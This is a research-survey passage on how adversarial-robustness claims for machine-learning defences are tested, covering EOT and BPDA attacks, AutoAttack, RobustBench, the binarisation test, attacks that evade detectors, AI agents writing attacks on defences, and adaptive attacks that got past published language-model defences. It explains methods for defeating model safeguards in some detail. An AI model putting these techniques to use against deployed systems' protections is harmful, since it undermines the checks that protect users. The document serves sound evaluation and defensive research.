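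Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, avoid randomness. Their defence changes the scores by a fixed rule, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction. They argue that averaging can't repair this. If the attacker averages k estimates, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / k

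More samples reduce the second term but not the first, so surviving EOT is weak evidence that such a defence is robust. The defence always gives the same image the same scores, so averaging ten queries gives no more information than one.

Their results on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, fit this explanation. The Square attack with EOT succeeded on 24.0% of images, and an attack that reverses direction when it stops making progress succeeded on 30.1%. Javeri and colleagues use the higher figure as the worst case. But the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 33.8% in their main test, apparently with the same budget, so the worst case should be at least 33.8%. EOT succeeded on 36.2% of images under random logit scaling, so the new defence's advantage over it is smaller than the 30.1% figure makes it look.

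A fixed bias also has to be large to stop an attack. If the attacker's direction is off by an angle θ, a small step still makes cos θ times the progress of a perfectly aimed one. On ten ImageNet images, the average error ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and for many it was near 50°, which leaves 64% of the progress. On CIFAR-10 it was about 25° to 28°, which leaves about 90%. The theoretical argument for slowing gradient estimation works best when the angle exceeds 90°, because the attacker then moves the wrong way. The measured angles suggest that the defence delays an attacker more than it blocks one, and the tests stopped at 1,000 queries.

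AAA-sine, an earlier defence of this type, bends the reported loss into a wave, so that an attacker who always moves downhill gets stuck in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues exploit this fixed rule with an attack that climbs for a while after getting stuck, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes another that does the same. The first raised the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the second cut accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. To counter such attacks, Fu and colleagues break the curve into short pieces, some sloping up and others down, so that the attacker can't tell which way to go.

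### Smoothing a model's confidence

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, study a white-box attack on a model's confidence, which some systems use to decide whether to accept its answer or refer the question to a person. The attacker changes the image by up to 8/255 to lower the confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones, without changing any of the answer's text.

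They measure the damage with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks wrong answers higher gives 0. As a defence, they tried randomised smoothing on a confidence score that a small classifier computes from the model's internal activity:

| Model and question set | Noise σ | No attack | Attack that ignores the smoothing | EOT attack that includes it |
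|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| InternVL3.5, GQA | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Without smoothing, the attack reduced the score for LLaVA-OneVision on GQA to 0.14, so smoothing raised the score by at most 0.06 against an attacker who knew about it. A tester who had only transferred the old attack would have judged the defence successful. The result doesn't contradict the proof of Cohen and colleagues, which covers a classifier's label and much smaller ℓ2 distances. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not run the EOT attack on the other two models in their study, and they limit their conclusion to the cases they tested.

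### Computing cost as a protection

EOT needs several gradients per step, and some designers treat this extra computation as part of the defence. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) protects vision transformers that save computation by dropping unimportant patches of an image. An attacker can alter the image so that the network keeps nearly all the patches and saves almost no computation. The defence randomly resizes the image by up to 10%, applies a median filter and compresses the image as a JPEG.

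On the larger of two networks, the defence reduced the share of the saving that the attack removed from 60.6% to 7.5%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5% to 76.5%. Goyal and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but they computed the attack without the defence. They write that an adaptive attacker would need EOT, "significantly increasing attack cost and generation time", and that JPEG's rounding would obstruct the gradients. They report no test with EOT or BPDA, although the 2018 re-test had used those methods to break random resizing and JPEG compression.

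The extra computation would be small. Their attack takes 500 steps, so ten samples per step would require 5,000 gradients. One pass through the larger network takes about 4.5 billion operations, and a gradient takes roughly three times as many. The total is about 68 trillion operations per image, or seven seconds on a processor that performs ten trillion a second. The defence itself adds almost no computation to each run of the network, whether by the user or the attacker.

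Diffusion purification supports the argument better. Goyal and colleagues estimate that one diffusion-based cleaner needs 594 billion operations per image. On the same assumptions, an attack of 200 steps with 20 samples each would take about 12 minutes per image. An attacker who needs one picture can easily wait that long, but a tester with 1,000 images would need more than eight days. Computing limits also weakened the testing in *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another defence based on transforming the input. It compares its defence with DiffPure, but tests DiffPure without full gradients because computing them needed more memory than was available. Its figure for DiffPure is therefore weak evidence of DiffPure's robustness, especially since *ADBM* had already computed full gradients a year earlier by recomputing values instead of storing them.

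## 2019 to 2026: how a claim of robustness should be tested

The designers of most of these defences had attacked their own work before publishing it. Their attacks failed because they were too weak, but the failures looked like evidence that the defences were strong. Since 2019 researchers have proposed guidelines, standard attacks and tests for the attacks. They disagree about how far a fixed procedure can replace an expert who studies the defence.

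### Guidelines for testers

The researchers who re-tested nine defences in 2018 advised designers to state what the attacker knows and may change, make a claim that others can test, and then attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. For example, a designer could claim 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The researchers also rejected artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

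In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded this advice into a set of guidelines. They define a threat model as a description of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the network's weights. People who attack a defence must also keep to its threat model. If designers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, an example that exceeds that length may be interesting but does not refute the claim, even if it stays within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1.

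The guidelines follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, which tells the defender to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't deduce it from the system's answers. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image meet these conditions, as long as their distribution is public. An attacker could deduce a fixed random vector added to the network's output, however, by working out what the output would be without it and subtracting that from the actual output.

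Carlini and colleagues also give a checklist of common mistakes. For a randomised defence, the tester should average over the randomness and confirm that the attack works when the random values are fixed. The tester should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each break a different half of the test images, no image survives both, but a tester who reports only one attack gets a robust accuracy of 50%.

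They warn that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could meet every item, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences, does not meet them all. They also ask designers to release their code and trained models. In the 2018 re-test, rebuilding the defences had taken five times as long as attacking them, and the invalid experiment on stochastic activation pruning used one of the rebuilt copies.

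### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers soon took up the advice about adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But they reported on every defence they had picked, so none was left out for resisting attack.

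They needed no new techniques. One of the thirteen, ME-Net, deletes random pixels from an image and fills the gaps with a method for estimating the missing entries of a matrix. Its designers had used BPDA with the identity, and had dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack several times. Restarts do little good if every step still follows the gradient from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients from 40 masks at each step. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

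| Attack on ME-Net | Network with ordinary training | Network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. As with thermometer encoding, the designers had probably trained the network on examples from too weak an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the first network without the random masks to find out why it still kept 15%. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images had apparently given it a little real robustness.

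Another defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues made a stronger attack by including the blending and averaging the gradient over several random blends at each step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network keeps without the defence.

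Averaging the gradients isn't always enough. One detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the logits move, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Its designers had tried EOT, which does produce examples that withstand noise. But the detector's score also rises when the network is unusually confident, and PGD keeps raising the confidence for as long as it runs. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but made the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, so that neither its confidence nor its stability looked unusual. The classifier mislabelled every attacked image, and the detector flagged none of them.

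In another evaluation, the only flaw was the attack's loss function. The defence has one detector per class, assigns the image to the class whose detector scores highest, and rejects the image if that score is low. Its designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. A change that raises these to 8 and 6 doubles the attack's loss but achieves nothing, because the correct class still leads by 2. More steps or a better optimiser would not have helped. Tramèr and colleagues, who had initially expected the defence to hold, instead maximised the lead of one wrong class over all other classes, trying each wrong class in turn. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

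### A fixed test for every defence

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so a tester has to study each defence individually.

In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, started from the opposite worry. Even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines often tested badly, so they wanted a test with nothing to adjust. The result was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

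- PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and resumes from the best image so far.
- The same method with a loss that does not change when a defence multiplies all the logits by a constant. It is a ratio of differences between logits, the same device that might undo random logit scaling.
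- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- The Square attack, which uses no gradients.

The variety of attacks matters, since on one network the first attack left 89.5% accuracy and the second left 0%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, and for all but one they got a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. For 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. For the one exception, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.03 points higher than a much longer attack had.

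Croce and Hein also reported nine results for randomised defences, all lower than the published figures, but six of the nine concern a single defence whose randomness had so little effect that they computed the examples without EOT.

The two papers cover some of the same defences, so their results can be compared:

| Defence | Designers' figure | AutoAttack | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
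| ME-Net, ordinary training | 40.8% | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 0.16% |

The last row compares different networks, but the gap is large enough to support Tramèr and colleagues, who say that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely. A tailored attack can also fall short of the best possible one. In the middle row, the automatic attack did 6 points better than the one designed by hand, probably on the same networks, since both groups got their ME-Net models from the designers.

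Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues accept existing attacks as a sanity check, so they disagree mostly about how much a good score proves. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by restricting which defences may enter their public ranking. A model must have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop that runs while it classifies. They exclude randomised models because EOT, though often effective, may not be sufficient to test them, and because robust accuracy has no single meaning when a model's answer changes from run to run. These restrictions make the ranking more reliable, but they exclude most of the defences that researchers have attacked with EOT, so the ranking doesn't help anyone judge those defences.

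For the models that do qualify, the program prints a warning if the Square attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop is one of the five warning signs of 2018. The k-winners-take-all defence prompted this rule. Running the Square attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut the defence's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The ranking also accepts outside attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. In 2026, Bunzel still describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

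*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) took automation a little further than *AutoAttack*, whose four attacks were chosen by people. It describes a program that assembles the combination of attacks automatically.

Detectors remain difficult for automatic attack tools, because an attack must fool the classifier and the detector at once. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains that attacks that add the two goals together often use too much of the budget on one of them. The paper's attack works on one goal at a time and removes from each step the part that would disturb the other. If the classifier's gradient is (1, 1) and the detector's is (−1, 0), the step against the classifier is (0, 1). The attack evaded four detectors. Against one of them,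 the success rate rose from the 2% reported by the detector's designers to 100%, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the network is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to find out, which they call the binarisation test. They change the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and check whether the attack finds it:

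1. Take a test image and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the outer copies another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

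The original image has the inner label. Every outer copy is within the budget and has the other label, so each is an adversarial example, and a competent attack should find one. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

They compare this to checking a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. In the same way, a failed test discredits the evidence for a defence without breaking the defence.

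One published attack scored 4%. Its designers had not frozen the statistics in the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals based on the images they process, so the network kept changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack's score rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

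For detectors, the test has two versions. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector misses, and in the second, one that it catches. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version. The published attack on one defence that uses a detector scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A better attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

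Zimmermann and colleagues examined thirteen defences that they or others had broken, and the test flagged the original evaluations of eleven. The other two evaluations passed despite their flaws. In one, the designers had aimed the attack away from the label the network gave, instead of away from the correct label, so on images that the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its new network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

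Another reason for caution is that testers can adjust the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Because this may well produce a pass eventually, the useful evidence is how far the attack outperforms random guessing at that setting. Even a large gap shows only that the attack can find examples planted in a modified network. The real network may have adversarial examples that are harder to find.

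A fail also needs interpretation, because four of the improved attacks scored below 95% even though each had broken its defence. One of these, by Bryniarski and colleagues, had reached a 100% success rate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack may exist, but it could have achieved little more. Perhaps the planted examples were harder to find than the real ones.

### AI agents as attackers

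AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every defence. An AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, which is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well language models do this without human help:

| System | Defences written as exercises | Defences from real research code |
|---|---|---|
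| The researchers' agent | 75% broken | 13% broken |
| A stronger language model | 54% broken | 21% broken |

The system that did better on the exercises did worse on real code, so exercises are a poor guide to whether an agent can test a published defence. The figures date from March 2025. AI agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so a late-2026 system would presumably break many more defences.

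Even at 21%, the results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The argument that some defence can stop any given attack applies only to fixed attacks, and an agent can change its attack after reading the defence's code. Agents could also take over the slow work of rebuilding defences. People would still have to check whether a failed attack was too weak, and whether a successful one targeted the defence its designers proposed.

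### Defences for language models

Attacks on image classifiers are comparatively easy to score, because each picture has a correct label and each attack has a numerical limit on how much it can change the picture. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that large language models have given researchers problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and an attacker can rewrite a whole request instead of changing it by a small, measurable amount. The attack success rates in two papers may therefore measure different things.

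The paper also points out that progress was slow, and testing often poor, even on the simpler problem of small changes to images. Defences for language models soon turned out to be often poorly tested too. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested published defences and got past most of them with adaptive attacks, although many of the designers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

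### Whether the assumed attacker is realistic

Most of these tests assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and makes changes too small to notice. Many practitioners find this threat hard to take seriously. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey of organisations. Most of them knew about adversarial examples, but one reaction was that the subject "looks futuristic". Real attackers seldom have the weights, and they often have easier options. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote to the 2019 guidelines that few people would profit from making a self-driving car misread a sign.

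They give other reasons for the standard. A network that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but not the reverse. A network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under larger, more realistic ones. The worst case also matters when there is no attacker. If a system fails in one of every billion random situations, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search might find one.

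These are good reasons to want white-box robustness, but it isn't the right test for every product. A defence that claims only to slow down attackers who see a model's scores should be tested against those attackers, as the guidelines' rule about threat models implies. Its designers still can't assume the method will stay secret.

Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial vision-language models without access to their weights, which makes the older research more relevant in practice. They accept that critics of adversarial examples had reasonably asked "so what?", and that stickers or unusual images often serve an attacker just as well. They answer that invisibility matters once people trust a model's description of a picture, because the user sees nothing wrong. Their experiments are strong evidence that attackers don't need white-box access, but weaker evidence about how to test defences,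 because they measured attacks on the models as deployed and did not compare defences.

Another objection is that an imperfect defence can still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. The 2018 advice dismisses this too quickly. The extra effort can matter if an attacker needs thousands of separate images or must use a service that limits queries, but it matters much less if one image is enough. In either case, the designer should state the effort in a form others can test, such as the number of queries or gradients an attack needs. Designers can overestimate this effort as easily as they can overestimate accuracy, as happened with random resizing and padding.

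A defence can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Carlini and colleagues note that any such loss may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and their consequences mild. Suppose a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points, the average that Bunzel found, and raises accuracy under attack from zero to 75%. It reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 9% of all inputs are attacks. Few systems are attacked that often, so such a defence is usually justified only if errors caused by attacks do much more harm than ordinary ones.
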